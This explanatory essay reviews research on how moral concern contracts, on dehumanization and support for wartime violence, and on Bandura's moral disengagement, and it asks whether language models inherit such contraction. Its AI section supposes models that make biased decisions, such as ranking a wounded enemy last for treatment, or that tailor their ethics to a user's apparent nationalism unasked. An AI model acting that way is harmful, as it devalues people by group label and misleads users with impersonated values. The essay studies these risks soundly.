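# How circles of moral concern contract, and whether AI systems inherit that contraction

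## What it means for moral concern to contract, in people and in language models

Moral concern is the weight a person gives to someone else's welfare or rights, in judgment, feeling or action. Nobody gives everyone equal weight. Suppose a passer-by finds a man lying beside a road with a broken leg. The man could be a neighbour, a foreigner or a soldier from an army at war with the passer-by's country. His leg would hurt as much in each case, but many people would do more for the neighbour than for the foreigner, and some would walk past the soldier. If the passer-by would have helped the soldier last year but leaves him there now because a war has begun, the passer-by's moral concern has contracted.

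Psychologists have studied such shifts in people for decades. A newer question is whether large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learn this contraction from the human-written text they are trained on. Companies then train the models to behave well. If the models do learn the contraction, does this later training remove it or only hide it?

Moral concern is usually pictured as a circle. In *The Expanding Circle* (1981), the philosopher Peter Singer described concern spreading from family and tribe to nation and race, and then towards all human beings. He thought reasoning itself partly drove this expansion. Someone who defends an action to others in the same society cannot just say "it benefits me", and so has to grant that other members' similar interests count as much. The same reasoning then extends to people in other societies, because one's own society is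 only one among many. Singer would limit the circle to beings that can feel pleasure or pain, which includes most animals but excludes trees and mountains. He is arguing about where ethics ought to end up, and concedes that virtually no one gives strangers' interests as much weight as their own or their family's.

A person's moral circle is the set of beings whose interests that person thinks matter, with more weight given to those near the centre. The psychologist Susan Opotow, in *Moral exclusion and injustice* (1990), defined moral exclusion as seeing others as outside the boundary within which moral rules and fairness apply. Those outside look expendable or undeserving, so harming them seems acceptable. The definition covers everything from discrimination to genocide. Opotow also identified three attitudes that mark inclusion. *Toward a Psychology of Moral Expansiveness* (Crimston, Hornsey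 and colleagues, 2018) lists them as believing that fairness applies to others, being willing to share community resources with them, and being willing to make sacrifices for their well-being. An army medic who treats wounded enemies in order of need, gives them scarce blood and crosses open ground to fetch them shows all three attitudes, though a medic could easily show only one.

### Measuring the circle

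Early studies asked people to mark who was inside their circle of moral concern and who was outside it. This method misses differences in degree, since a person can have some moral concern for a stranger, but not much. *Moral Expansiveness* (Crimston, Hornsey and colleagues, 2016) introduced a graded measure, the Moral Expansiveness Scale. Participants place 30 entities into four zones. The inner circle (3 points) is for entities they feel morally obligated to and personally responsible for, the outer circle (2) for those of moderate concern, the fringes (1) for those of minimal concern and no obligation, and the outside (0) for those whose treatment it would make no sense to worry about. Total scores range from 0 to 90.

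The 30 entities fall into ten categories of three, so each category has a maximum of 9. These are the averages for 117 Americans whom the researchers recruited online:

| Category | Entities | Mean (out of 9) |
|---|---|---|
| Family and friends | parent, friend, partner | 8.90 |
| Ingroup | American citizen, somebody from the neighbourhood, co-worker | 6.40 |
| Revered | US president, US soldier, charity worker | 5.39 |
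| Stigmatized | refugee, gay person, person with an intellectual disability | 5.35 |
| Outgroup | foreign citizen, member of the opposing party, person of different beliefs | 4.52 |
| High-sentience animals | chimpanzee, dolphin, cow | 3.85 |
| Environment | coral reef, old-growth forest, Grand Canyon | 3.53 |
| Low-sentience animals | chicken, fish, bee | 2.64 |
| Plants | redwood, apple tree, rose bush | 2.52 |
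| Villains | murderer, terrorist, child molester | 1.10 |

An ingroup is the group a person belongs to, and an outgroup is one they see as "them". On average, ingroup members scored about 2.1 points out of 3 and outgroup members about 1.5, a gap of about 0.6 of a zone.

 

The scale has no entry for an enemy. The only soldier it lists is American, under "revered", and the closest entry to an enemy is the terrorist.

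People agreed almost completely about family and friends (a standard deviation of 0.40) and much less about outgroups (1.92). Total scores ran from 17 to 84. The researchers dropped participants who rated villains above family or ingroup members because they judged that these people were not taking the task seriously. This makes the ordering look slightly neater, but they excluded only nine of 126 people for this and for failed attention checks, so it cannot have moved the averages far.

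In a second sample of 119, high scorers tended to put humanitarian causes abroad ahead of American interests (a correlation of 0.42) and, more weakly, to be willing to give a kidney to people such as a refugee or a convicted murderer (0.25). In a third study, 289 people imagined a dictator about to wipe out various groups unless a volunteer died in their place. High scorers were more willing to volunteer (0.25), and the scale still improved the prediction slightly after the researchers controlled for 17 other measures, including empathy. These results all concern imagined choices. Only the final study recorded behaviour, by giving 89 students the chance to stay behind, unpaid, and write in support of legal personhood for a chimpanzee called Tommy. Each extra point on the scale was associated with about 6% higher odds of writing, though the lower end of the confidence interval was no effect.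 This is decent evidence that the score means something, although the behaviour concerned a chimpanzee rather than a human outsider.

Han and Graham used a simpler measure than the graded one in *Going in, moral, circles*. Students picked the outer limit of their circle from 16 steps, running from immediate family through "people in one's country" to all things in existence. Each step includes all the earlier ones, so this measure can't represent a person who cares a great deal about coral reefs and very little about foreigners. Crimston and colleagues expect such people to exist, and the graded measure can represent them.

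### Uneven, shrinking or hostile

A low score for foreigners does not by itself show contraction, because concern can weaken with social distance without disappearing. *Outsiders* (Singer, 2004) quotes two views of moral obligation that illustrate the difference. The Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick described kindness as due first to parents, spouse and children, then in lesser degrees to other kin, friends, neighbours and countrymen, and on outwards. The Nazi leader Heinrich Himmler recognised no obligation to people outside "our blood". He told SS officers in a 1943 speech that whether 10,000 Russian women collapsed while digging a tank ditch interested him only so far as the ditch got finished.

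Singer defends some forms of caring more about people close to us. On the early Israeli kibbutzim, communal farms that tried to raise all children alike, mothers crept into the nursery at night to kiss their own. Suppressing that attachment has large downsides and few benefits, so even an impartial observer has reason to accept the attachment. Singer finds no such defence for partiality by race. One can dispute where he draws the line, but caring more for one's own child is clearly compatible with caring steadily about other people's children.

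Contraction here means a drop in the concern a being or group receives, caused by context, time or upbringing without any change in the being itself. Upbringing is included because children in some studies draw wider circles than adults. Showing contraction requires a comparison. For example, Crimston and colleagues cite a finding that meat-eaters credit the same cow with less moral worth when they are about to eat beef. Scarcity has a similar effect, making outsiders look more exploitable. The wording of the task also matters, since people who decide whom to exclude end up with larger circles than people who decide whom to include.

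The condition about the being itself is harder to apply in war. An armed enemy is dangerous, and someone who gives the enemy's safety less weight may be responding to the danger. This is why the man by the road in the example has a broken leg. He threatens nobody, so any loss of concern for him is due to the label.

Hostility is also distinct from contraction. Marilynn Brewer (1999), in *The Psychology of Prejudice*, reviewed cross-cultural and laboratory findings and concluded that much discrimination comes from preferring insiders, with no direct hostility to outsiders. Researchers have since built a tool that measures general helpfulness and ingroup favouritism separately, which the Max Planck Institute described in *How Parochialism and Altruism Shape Our Conflict Behavior* (2025). A person can hate a group steadily for forty years without their moral concern contracting in that time.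 Concern can also contract without hatred, and Himmler used the word "indifference" about the Russians. Dehumanization, which means seeing or describing people as less than fully human, can accompany either hostility or contraction.

### How little a group needs

In the early 1970s the social psychologist Henri Tajfel tested how little it takes to make people think of themselves as a group. Boys of 14 and 15 guessed how many dots were on a screen, or chose between paintings by Klee and Kandinsky. Tajfel assigned each boy to a group at random, but told him privately that the assignment was based on his answers. Each boy then used tables of paired payoffs to divide money between anonymous others, never himself. *Minimal Group Effect*, by Sánchez-Zavala, Corral Frías and Lucas, reports that the boys favoured their own group, even when a different choice would have given everyone more in total.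 A group based only on an arbitrary label like this is called a minimal group.

According to a meta-analysis that Sánchez-Zavala and colleagues summarise, this favouritism grows when experimenters first stress loyalty or present the outgroup as immoral, and shrinks when they stress equality. A 2025 study found favouritism in all 20 countries it covered, though its strength varied.

Whether groups are the cause is now in some doubt. *Unequal resource division occurs in the absence of group division and identity* (Deschrijver and Ramsey, 2025) reports seven experiments without groups, in which more than 1,400 people divided money when one other person had made the same or a different dot estimate, painting choice or coin flip. The person who matched received 43.1% more. Some apparent group loyalty may therefore be a simpler preference for people who resemble oneself. The University of Sydney's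 *Discrimination can arise from individual, random differences* (2025) suggests this may be because noticing a difference often brings a conflict signal in the brain and some negative emotion. A language model has no such brain, so if it splits money the same way, its training is the more likely source.

### From human text to a model's decisions

Developers make a language model in two stages. First, they run a very large body of text through a neural network and repeatedly adjust the network's internal numbers to make it better at predicting the next word. This produces a base model, which continues whatever text it is given, such as the first lines of a letter. The second stage, post-training, turns the base model into an assistant. Developers train it on examples of good answers to requests (instruction tuning), then have people or other AI systems judge its answers and adjust it to give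 more of the kind the judges prefer.

Attitudes can enter at either stage. In the first stage, a model can pick up the attitude that foreigners matter less even if no text states it. If newspapers tend to name their own country's dead and give the other side's as a round number, a network that predicts newspapers well will do the same. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) cites evidence that researchers can detect moral categories such as care and loyalty in a model's internal activity with a simple linear method, which suggests that models can form these categories without explicit moral teaching. Loyalty is relevant here because people who stress it tend to score lower on the Moral Expansiveness Scale. In post-training, the model can also pick up the judges' own preferences.

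A model might "inherit" contraction in the sense that it copies biased language, completing sentences about "them" in harsher words than sentences about "us". We would learn something about the text it produces from this, but possibly little about how it would treat anyone.

A language model might also give biased answers because it is predicting what a biased person would say. That is appropriate when a historian asks for a 1914 nationalist's view of a wounded enemy, but it is a problem when nobody asked for the impersonation. *Large Language Model Psychometrics* (2025), a review of the field, reports work by Simmons showing that models fit their moral justifications to whatever political identity the prompt suggests. A user who merely sounds like a nationalist might therefore get answers that reflect a nationalist's ethics.

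The model might also make biased decisions itself, such as ranking the enemy last for treatment. Such decisions harm people directly, and a model that endorses impartial principles can still make them. *The Greatest Good Benchmark* (2025) found that most models strongly endorse impartial concern for others, unlike a sample of ordinary people. Small models were the most extreme, and larger ones were closer to the human answers. But *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* describes research that found a gap between models' abstract principles and their concrete judgments. *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that larger models come steadily closer to human preferences in dilemmas about whom a self-driving car should spare. Where those preferences favour some people over others, a model that matches them more closely will too.

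The human experiments are also hard to apply to models because a model has no family, street or country, and so no obvious ingroup. Tajfel told the boys in his experiments which group they were in. An experimenter can likewise assign a model a group ("you are an officer in this army"), but any favouritism that follows could be an accurate prediction of how officers behave. The model's ingroup might instead be the user's group, or the people who wrote most of its training text. A test that assigns no role and changes only the label on the injured man avoids some of this ambiguity.

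All such tests record behaviour and do not show whether a model feels anything towards the man by the road. For models, "concern" therefore refers only to how much his welfare counts in what they write and do.

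## Dehumanization and support for violence in present-day wars

People at war sometimes describe the enemy as animals or vermin. Many scholars think that seeing a group as less than human makes people more willing to harm it, an idea called the dehumanization hypothesis. But people who call a group vermin usually hate it too, so hatred alone might explain the violence, and "vermin" might be just one more way of expressing that hatred.

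Landry, Ghezae and colleagues (2025) tested these explanations against each other in *The Uniquely Powerful Impact of Explicit, Blatant Dehumanization*, using a meta-analysis, seven surveys and an experiment. They studied blatant dehumanization, the open and conscious denial that a group is fully human, and its relationship to support for violence. In the surveys and the experiment, they measured that support by whether people agreed with statements about killing and war crimes. They did not measure violent acts, and they acknowledge that attitudes do not always predict behaviour.

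### The Ascent of Man scale

Most of this research uses a scale that the psychologist Nour Kteily and colleagues built in 2015 around the "Ascent of Man". This popular image shows five silhouettes, from a human ancestor on all fours to a modern human standing upright. Participants use the picture to rate a group from 0 to 100. In Landry's surveys, 0 meant "not at all human" and 100 "fully human". Researchers call the measure blatant because its purpose is obvious to participants. Some worried that using the scale might teach people to see others as ape-like, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dehumanization* (2025) describes a study that tested for this effect and found no evidence of it.

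Researchers usually measure dislike with a "feeling thermometer", which runs from extremely cold to extremely warm. These ratings don't always match ratings of how human a group is. In one cross-cultural project, participants in every sample felt colder towards outgroups than towards their own group, but those in several samples rated high-status outgroups as at least as human as their own. Still, someone who hates a group may give it a low rating on a slider labelled "human" just to express that hatred.

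### Separating dehumanization from dislike

The meta-analysis pooled 120 samples containing 128,022 people. Support for violence had a correlation of .35 with dehumanization and .16 with dislike. (A correlation of 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means a perfect one.) Dehumanization and dislike correlate with each other at .40, so dislike could account for some of the .35 correlation. Landry and colleagues therefore entered both into a single regression, which estimates how well each attitude predicts support for violence when the other is held constant. Dehumanization had a coefficient of .30, while dislike had a coefficient of .04, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

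With two predictors, each coefficient can be calculated from the three correlations. The coefficient for dehumanization is (.35 − .16 × .40) / (1 − .40²), or about .34. For dislike it is (.16 − .35 × .40) / (1 − .40²), or about .02. The published figures differ a little because the researchers re-estimated all three correlations together. If two people feel equally cold towards a group, the one who rates it as less human will tend to support more violence against it. Knowing which of them feels colder barely helps to predict their support for violence if they rate the group as equally human.

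This result is weaker than it looks, because 63% of the dislike effects came from measures of general cold feeling. Those measures correlated only .09 with support for violence, compared with .25 for intense emotions such as anger and .33 for prejudiced attitudes, which is close to the figure for dehumanization. If hatred is measured poorly, the dehumanization rating can reflect some of the hatred that the other measure missed. Also, 97% of the effects came from the United States, the United Kingdom and Germany, so they are limited evidence about people living through a war.

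Dehumanization correlated at .13 with support for minor harm such as hitting, .35 with support for severe harm such as torture, and .37 with support for killing. For dislike, the correlations were .22, .29 and .13, respectively. The overall tests for these differences were not significant, so the pattern is suggestive at most. Dehumanization was most closely related to support for violence when the target was a wartime enemy or someone who had broken a moral norm.

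Nearly half the records (41 of 88) were the researchers' own datasets. The correlations held up when they removed the unpublished ones.

### Surveys during four conflicts

The researchers dealt with the thermometer problem by using much fuller measures of dislike in seven surveys of 3,773 people between October 2023 and March 2024. Russians and Ukrainians rated each other during their war, and Israelis and Palestinians rated each other about a month after the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023. Indian Hindus and Muslims rated each other amid riots and murders. Americans rated Russian soldiers, Islamic terrorists and pedophiles.

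In the questions about violence, Russians and Ukrainians said whether their side should execute captured soldiers, or bomb major cities even if many civilians would die. Israelis and Palestinians responded to statements including one that called for killing everyone on the other side. The Indian questions were narrower and concerned killing the other religion's extremists.

This time the regressions included contempt, anger, disgust and hatred, along with beliefs that the group was immoral or stupid. Some also included aggressive personality and authoritarianism. Dehumanization still predicted support for violence in all seven samples. The coefficient in the table shows how many standard deviations support rises when dehumanization rises by one standard deviation and the other measures are held constant.

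| Who rated whom | People | Coefficient | Rated the group 70 or lower | Of those, meant it literally |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ukrainians on Russians | 534 | .40 | 71% | 67% |
| Americans on three groups | 396 | .36 | 55% | 58% |
| Palestinians on Israelis | 426 | .35 | – | – |
| Israelis on Palestinians | 900 | .31 | 38% | 54% |
| Russians on Ukrainians | 548 | .25 | 15% | 42% |
| Muslims on Hindus | 485 | .25 | 13% | 56% |
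| Hindus on Muslims | 484 | .14 | 20% | 56% |

The researchers also compared dehumanization with each of the other predictors. It was a significantly stronger predictor in 69% of comparisons and never a significantly weaker one. This is much better evidence than the meta-analysis provides that blatant dehumanization is more than strong dislike.

The Palestinian result deserves the least weight because it comes from a convenience sample of the diaspora with 83% attrition. The researchers found no sign that age, gender, education, income or a connection to Gaza affected who dropped out. But people who found the questions repellent may have been more likely to quit, and those checks would not reveal it.

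The last two columns come from a follow-up question. The researchers showed everyone who had rated the group at 70 or lower their answer again and asked what they had meant by it. Participants could choose a metaphorical meaning, that they saw the group as fully human but were expressing some other attitude, or a literal one, that they believed the group was truly less than human "in some sense". The Palestinian sample did not get this question because of a programming error. Of the 1,180 people who answered, 59% chose the literal meaning. They supported violence more than those who chose the metaphorical one, by 0.41 points on a seven-point scale, when slider ratings and dislike were held equal.

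Multiplying the two columns gives the share of respondents who said the other group was literally less than human in some sense. That share was 48% among Ukrainians asked about Russians, about 20% among Israelis asked about Palestinians, and 6% among Russians asked about Ukrainians. Blatant dehumanization therefore seems too rare among ordinary Russians to explain much of the war, and among Ukrainians it looks more like a result of being attacked.

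Whether their concern had contracted is a separate matter, because nobody gave these people the same questions before the fighting.

### An experiment on Russian soldiers

An experiment can show change, but teaching people to see others as subhuman would be hard to defend, so Landry and colleagues tried to reduce dehumanization instead. They randomly assigned 753 Americans to two groups. One group read a news article about Russian soldiers who had disobeyed orders to advance and regretted the invasion, then watched videos in which soldiers expressed guilt and disgust at what they had been ordered to do. The other group saw nothing.

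The Americans who saw it dehumanized Russian soldiers less, by about half a standard deviation. Their support for Ukrainians committing war crimes against those soldiers, such as executing prisoners, fell by 0.59 points on a seven-point scale. Every measure of dislike also fell, so the researchers used mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect runs through each of several routes. Dehumanization accounted for an estimated −0.24 of the total effect of −0.33. Intense emotions and beliefs about the soldiers' intelligence accounted for smaller shares.

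The evidence that the material reduced support for war crimes is solid, but the evidence for why is weaker. Participants reported all their attitudes in one sitting, so the researchers had to assume the order in which those attitudes changed, as they acknowledge. The comparison group saw nothing, which made it easy for the other participants to guess what the researchers hoped to find. Those who saw the material also learned that some of these soldiers had refused orders, so they may have opposed shooting prisoners simply because they thought the prisoners less guilty. The researchers also paid people to watch the videos, but someone convinced that Russians are subhuman is unlikely to seek them out.

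### The case that enemies are hated as humans

*Seven challenges for the dehumanisation hypothesis*, by the psychologist Harriet Over (2019), bases much of its case against the hypothesis on evidence that perpetrators see their victims as human. Propagandists who compare people to parasites often call them swindlers and thieves in the same text, and only a human can be those things. They also credit their victims with cunning and malice, so they clearly think the victims have minds. Perpetrators humiliate people, force them to watch others die and kill some in public as a warning to the rest, which would make no sense if they really saw their victims as animals. Over concludes that groups often suffer violence because of human qualities that others see in them, such as spite.

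Over also doubts that comparing someone to an animal reveals a belief about that person's humanity. Rwandan propagandists compared the Tutsi minority to snakes, but American revolutionaries put a rattlesnake on their own flag. Some laboratory studies find that people associate Black Americans with apes, but people can associate two things without believing they are alike, just as a rat can learn that a grey square signals food without trying to eat the square.

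Which traits people see as distinctively human also depends on the comparison. When researchers ask how people differ from animals, participants name reason and refinement. Over predicts that if they were asked how people differ from angels, they would more often name greed and jealousy, which people readily attribute to outgroups. Being seen as less than human also does not by itself put someone in danger. Parents love their babies without thinking them rational or refined, and many people love their dogs.

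Over proposes instead that animal insults are efficient. "Louse" conveys a threat, as "enemy" does, but also that the threat is dirty, low in status and just like all the others. If that is right, a language model that has learned to associate a people with lice has learned to represent them as contemptible, but not as members of another species.

The researchers Over criticized replied that the critique misdescribed their work. Vaes, Paladino and Haslam (2021), in *Seven Clarifications on the Psychology of Dehumanization*, called its target a straw man. They said that dehumanizing people means seeing them as lesser humans, by degrees, and that nobody claims it always leads to harm. Giner-Sorolla, Burgmer and Demir (2021), in *Commentary on Over (2021)*, also thought the challenges were aimed at an exaggerated version of the research, though they welcomed the questions Over raised for future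 work. This reply answers the examples of dogs and babies fairly easily, since a tendency can have exceptions. Landry's follow-up question also counts against the idea that "less than human" is always a figure of speech, but Over is partly right about this, since 41% said they had meant it as one.

Humiliation is harder to explain, because perpetrators treat their victims as subhuman while plainly recognising human things about them. Philosophers call this the paradox of dehumanization. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher David Livingstone Smith accepts that perpetrators see their victims in both ways. Propaganda persuades them that the victim is subhuman, but they still automatically recognise a human being when they see the victim's face. Smith suggests that Himmler favoured gas chambers partly because they reduced these face-to-face encounters. If so,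 the guards probably had trouble seeing their victims as vermin.

Another solution is to distinguish two senses of being human. Phillips, in *Normative Dehumanization and the Ordinary Concept of a True Human*, separates descriptive dehumanization, which denies that someone fully belongs to the human species, from normative dehumanization, which denies that someone has a deep commitment to good moral values. In an earlier experiment, people agreed that an evil man called Jim was biologically human but in a deeper sense "not a true human after all". They said the reverse about a kind alien called Xanthon. On this view, a perpetrator can consistently see an enemy as a human being who deserves punishment and as not truly human.

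The psychologist Paul Bloom objected that this makes dehumanization far too broad, because thinking anything sufficiently bad about a person would then count as dehumanizing them. Phillips answered with two characters, Michael, who is morally perfect, and William, who tries to be good but sometimes lies or cheats. The 204 participants in the analysis rated Michael closer to the ideal human (76 against 56 out of 100) but William as more of a true human (84 against 65). So people do not use "true human" simply as praise. In a later study, denying true humanity predicted hostility to outgroups even after Phillips controlled for dislike.

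Phillips's distinction also affects how to read the wartime surveys. Someone who says that Russians are less than human "in some sense" might mean their species or their morals, and the question did not separate the two. If they mean only morals, the answer is close to ordinary condemnation. But dehumanization still predicted support for violence after Landry's regressions controlled for how immoral people thought the group was, so it seems to involve more than moral condemnation.

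### Violence for gain and violence as punishment

A different objection holds that dehumanization matters only for some violence. In *Dehumanization increases instrumental violence, but not moral violence*, Rai, Valdesolo and Graham (2017) distinguished instrumental violence, which harms people as a means to something else, from moral violence, which harms them because they seem to deserve it. Someone who wants to punish a man needs him to have intended what he did and to understand why he is suffering, so denying him a mind would defeat the purpose. They therefore defined dehumanization as denying that someone has a mind, and had participants rate each target's capacity for planning, pain, love and anger.

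In the first experiment, with 187 people, those who saw less mind in sweatshop workers and laboratory animals approved more of using them (a correlation of −.39 between perceived mind and approval). The correlation for executing murderers and killing enemy soldiers was −.01. Half of the cases about using others involved animals, though, and believing that a mouse has little mind isn't dehumanization. The second experiment avoids this problem and is closer to war, because its 101 participants answered questions about drone strikes. When the question mentioned Iraqi civilians dying as collateral damage, participants who saw less mind in the civilians approved more of the strikes (−.34). When it mentioned deaths of terrorists from the Islamic State group, there was no reliable relationship between the mind participants saw in the terrorists and approval (.11).

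The remaining three experiments changed the motive directly. In one, 363 people said how willing they would be to break a stranger's thumb, either for $2 million or because he recruited poor young women into prostitution. Some read only that he was a man, while others read that he was called John and was ambitious, imaginative, high-strung and insecure. For money, people were more willing to hurt the anonymous man (4.64 out of 7) than John (3.90). For punishment, the description made no difference (4.04 and 4.13). This is the main evidence that dehumanizing someone causes instrumental violence, and it is not very strong. The description's effect did not differ significantly between the two motives (p = .086). The experiment also only withheld the man's name and personality, which is much milder than calling him a cockroach.

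In the next experiment, 352 people read about a stranger, and some of them imagined pricking his finger with a pin. Those who imagined doing it for $10 saw less mind in him than those who imagined no harm (3.91 against 4.46 out of 5). Those who imagined punishing an evil stranger saw, if anything, slightly more mind in him. In the last experiment, with 362 people, the stranger was asleep, which made him seem to have less of a mind to begin with. Imagining hurting him for money made no reliable difference, but imagining punishing him raised his rating from 2.98 to 3.60, apparently because people attributed to him more of the mind he would need to deserve punishment.

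Rai and colleagues suggest that Nazi comparisons of Jews to rats may have dulled the German public's sympathy more than they fueled Nazi officials' hatred. If so, the public's moral concern contracted without hostility. A soldier who takes revenge on a prisoner, by contrast, may think a great deal about the prisoner's feelings.

Landry and colleagues think much of this dispute comes from using "dehumanization" for two different things. Rai's participants rated minds, while Landry's rated humanity directly, and a person can see an enemy as intelligent, capable of suffering and still less than human. Landry and colleagues also argue that blatant dehumanization can contribute to moral violence by making the enemy look evil beyond repair and killing look like a duty. Executing soldiers who took part in an invasion looks very much like punishment, and in their American experiment dehumanization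 was the strongest predictor of support for such war crimes. The evidence that it also causes that support comes from the mediation analysis, which is shakier. The Russian and Ukrainian surveys cannot settle the dispute, because they combined executing prisoners and bombing cities in a single score.

Both findings can be right. Not thinking about people's minds makes it easier to sacrifice them for something else, and those who openly rate others as less than human are more likely to want them dead. On current evidence, ignoring people's minds matters most when civilians are in the way, while open dehumanization matters most for enemies whom people blame.

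### Subtler kinds of dehumanization

Much of the research since 2000 has dealt with infrahumanization, which is milder than either. It means seeing outgroup members as feeling fewer of the emotions that people consider uniquely human, such as guilt and nostalgia. Fear and pleasure do not count, because people think animals feel them too. Participants say which emotions are typical of their own group and of another group, usually without realising that the researcher is measuring dehumanization. A related approach uses traits instead, such as being civilised, which supposedly sets humans apart from animals, or warmth, which supposedly sets them apart from machines.

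These measures may reflect dislike rather than dehumanization. Although guilt is unpleasant, people who feel it tend to be considerate, so someone who says that foreigners feel less guilt may just mean that foreigners are less nice. *To what extent is research on infrahumanization confounded by intergroup preference?* (Bunce, Eggleston and colleagues, 2025) examined how common this problem was. Six hundred people rated 250 emotion terms, with 200 people rating how uniquely human each emotion was, 200 how kind a person who often felt it would be, and 200 how pleasant it was. In 79.6% of 152 published studies, the "human" emotions were also linked to significantly more kindness than the ones shared with animals.

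Brennan (2024), in *Rethinking Models of Subtle Dehumanization in Social Psychology*, ran 11 studies with 1,748 participants to separate dehumanization from negative views of others and ingroup preference. In six studies on punishment and parole for criminals such as thieves and violent offenders, attributing undesirable traits to the criminals predicted harsher treatment, but denying them uniquely human traits did not. Three more tested whether people play down the human emotions of outsiders whom their own group has harmed through climate change or the fast-fashion industry. Participants thought the victims felt bad, regardless of whether the emotion was uniquely human or their own group was responsible. In the last two studies, on immigrants to Britain and on Irish Travellers, ingroup preference better explained the apparent infrahumanization. Across all 11 studies, Brennan found no evidence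 of dehumanization through traits or emotions.

Defenders do not accept that this discredits the whole literature. Jeroen Vaes, one of Over's critics, has argued that many more studies separate infrahumanization from ordinary prejudice than the sceptics admit. Vaes and colleagues also maintain that spite, though human, has more to do with whether a person is good than with whether a person is human. But they now grant part of the criticism. *A Process Account of Dehumanization* concedes that trait measures become a problem when there is another reason to deny someone a trait. Adults credit children with fewer "human" traits, for instance, partly because the lists include advanced thinking. The critics have the stronger case here, because most of the older evidence for infrahumanization can't distinguish it from a preference for one's own group, and the studies that can distinguish them have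 mostly found evidence against infrahumanization. Those newer studies come largely from one group at the University of York, which includes Over and Brennan, so tests by other laboratories would help.

None of this applies to the Ascent of Man scale, which uses no emotions or traits. *No Evidence of Infrahumanization or Trait-Based Dehumanization in Children's Evaluation* describes earlier research in which people rated many outgroups as blatantly less human without denying them uniquely human emotions or traits. Some of these were minimal groups, where an arbitrary label was enough to lower the rating. Across studies, the correlations between different measures of dehumanization range from zero to moderate. A person may therefore agree that an enemy soldier feels guilt and nostalgia and still want him shot after he surrenders.

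## How people in wartime excuse harm to the enemy

A person can believe that killing helpless people is wrong and still want an enemy soldier shot after he surrenders. The psychologist Albert Bandura used the term "moral disengagement" for the process that makes this possible. People who disengage keep their moral standards but stop applying them to a particular act, so they can do harm without thinking worse of themselves.

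*Moral Disengagement in the Perpetration of Inhumanities* (Bandura, 1999) begins with how people restrain themselves in ordinary life. Young children behave well mostly because other people tell them to and punish them when they don't. As they grow up, they adopt standards of their own, compare their conduct with those standards, and feel pride or self-reproach. They can usually tell in advance which acts would make them despise themselves, so they avoid those acts. But people don't reproach themselves if they don't think they are doing wrong, or don't think they are the ones doing it.

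If Bandura is right, an army can turn civilians into willing killers by changing how they see killing, without changing their personalities or values. Bandura (1990), in *Mechanisms of Moral Disengagement in Terrorism*, gives the example of Sergeant York, an American who registered as a conscientious objector because of his religious convictions. The authorities turned down his appeals, and his battalion commander quoted the Bible to persuade him that a Christian could fight and kill in the right circumstances. York prayed about it at length, came to agree, and became a famously effective soldier.

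### Eight ways to avoid self-reproach

Bandura lists eight mechanisms that change how people see the act, their own part in it, its effects or its victims. Most of the examples below are Bandura's, but the missile factory example comes from Reichert, in *Moral Disengagement and the Support for Military Force*.

| Mechanism | What people do | Wartime example |
|---|---|---|
| Moral justification | Present the harm as serving a worthy cause | A soldier sees himself as fighting a ruthless oppressor |
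| Euphemistic labelling | Give the harm a cleaner name | An air force calls bombing "servicing the target" |
| Advantageous comparison | Set the harm beside something worse | Defenders of the Vietnam War contrast its destruction with Communist enslavement |
| Displacement of responsibility | Attribute the act to an authority | Nazi prison commandants say they were carrying out orders |
| Diffusion of responsibility | Share the act among so many people that nobody feels responsible | A foreman in a missile factory thinks about output and not about where the missiles land |
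| Disregard or distortion of consequences | Avoid, play down or dispute evidence of the harm | An arms dealer makes a point of not learning what his customers do with the weapons |
| Dehumanization | See the victims as less than human | Soldiers call the enemy "savages" |
| Attribution of blame | Hold the victims or the circumstances responsible | Each side picks out an enemy attack as the start of the fighting and calls its own attacks defence |

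Bandura considers justification, euphemism and comparison the most powerful group of excuses, because they can replace guilt with pride. A soldier who believes in the cause may work hard at killing and feel good about doing it well.

Laboratory studies support some of the mechanisms. In a 1975 study by Diener and colleagues, which Bandura cites, adults attacked another person more aggressively when the attacks had a sporting name than when they were called aggression. In Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments, an authority ordered people to hurt someone and told them he took full responsibility. They obeyed less often as the victim's pain became easier to see and hear. Bandura adds that people who displace responsibility still keep some sense of it. The most useful subordinates feel a strong duty to their superiors but no responsibility for the people they harm, so they work conscientiously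 even when nobody is watching.

Disengagement also tends to be gradual. People start with mildly harmful acts that make them uncomfortable, and the discomfort fades with repetition until they can do things that would once have horrified them. *Selective Moral Disengagement in the Exercise of Moral Agency* (Bandura, 2002) quotes a prison guard who strapped prisoners' legs to the chair during 126 gas executions. He used to think about it after he got home, but eventually "it was just another job".

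Some of these "excuses" may be good reasons. Someone who lies to soldiers about a refugee in the attic still cares about honesty, but cares more about the refugee. York may have changed his mind about what his religion allowed. "They attacked us first" is sometimes true, and it can justify fighting back. The phrase "collateral damage", by contrast, is not a reason and only makes the dead harder to picture. Justifying a war or blaming the enemy therefore counts as disengagement only if the claim is false or would not excuse the harm even if true. Researchers can't determine this from a questionnaire that records only whether people agree with the claim.

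### The 1975 shock experiment

Bandura tested two of the mechanisms, dehumanization and diffusion of responsibility, in a 1975 experiment with Underwood and Fromson. Participants supervised a group of problem solvers and could punish poor performance with electric shocks of varying strength, not knowing that nobody received the shocks. Some supervisors chose the strength alone and others chose it jointly.

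The supervisors also heard the people they were punishing described in different ways, according to *Animalistic slurs increase harm by changing perceptions of social desirability* (Enock and Over, 2023). The humanized group was called "perceptive" and "understanding", while the dehumanized group was called an animalistic, "rotten" bunch. In a neutral condition, the supervisors heard nothing about the group's character.

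Over ten rounds, supervisors gave dehumanized people stronger shocks than humanized people. They also gave stronger shocks when they decided jointly than when each was personally responsible, and they punished especially harshly when they decided jointly and the group was dehumanized.

The researchers also varied whether the shocks improved performance. Even when they reliably did, supervisors did not punish humanized people harshly. When shocks usually made performance worse, supervisors of dehumanized people increased them steeply. Bandura thinks these supervisors took each failure as further proof that the group deserved punishment.

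Supervisors who were personally responsible for shocking people described in humanizing terms rarely made excuses for it, and all disapproved of the punishment. Those who jointly punished people described in dehumanizing terms often justified it. Supervisors who made excuses generally gave harsher shocks than those who disapproved. Because the researchers controlled what supervisors heard about the group, the description must have caused the difference in shocks between those conditions. But the researchers didn't assign supervisors to make excuses, so the excuses could have led to harsher shocks or followed from them.

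It is also unclear which part of the description mattered. Enock and Over point out that the two groups differed in likeability as well as in whether they were compared to animals. The neutral condition does not separate these differences, because "rotten" is an insult even without the animal comparison.

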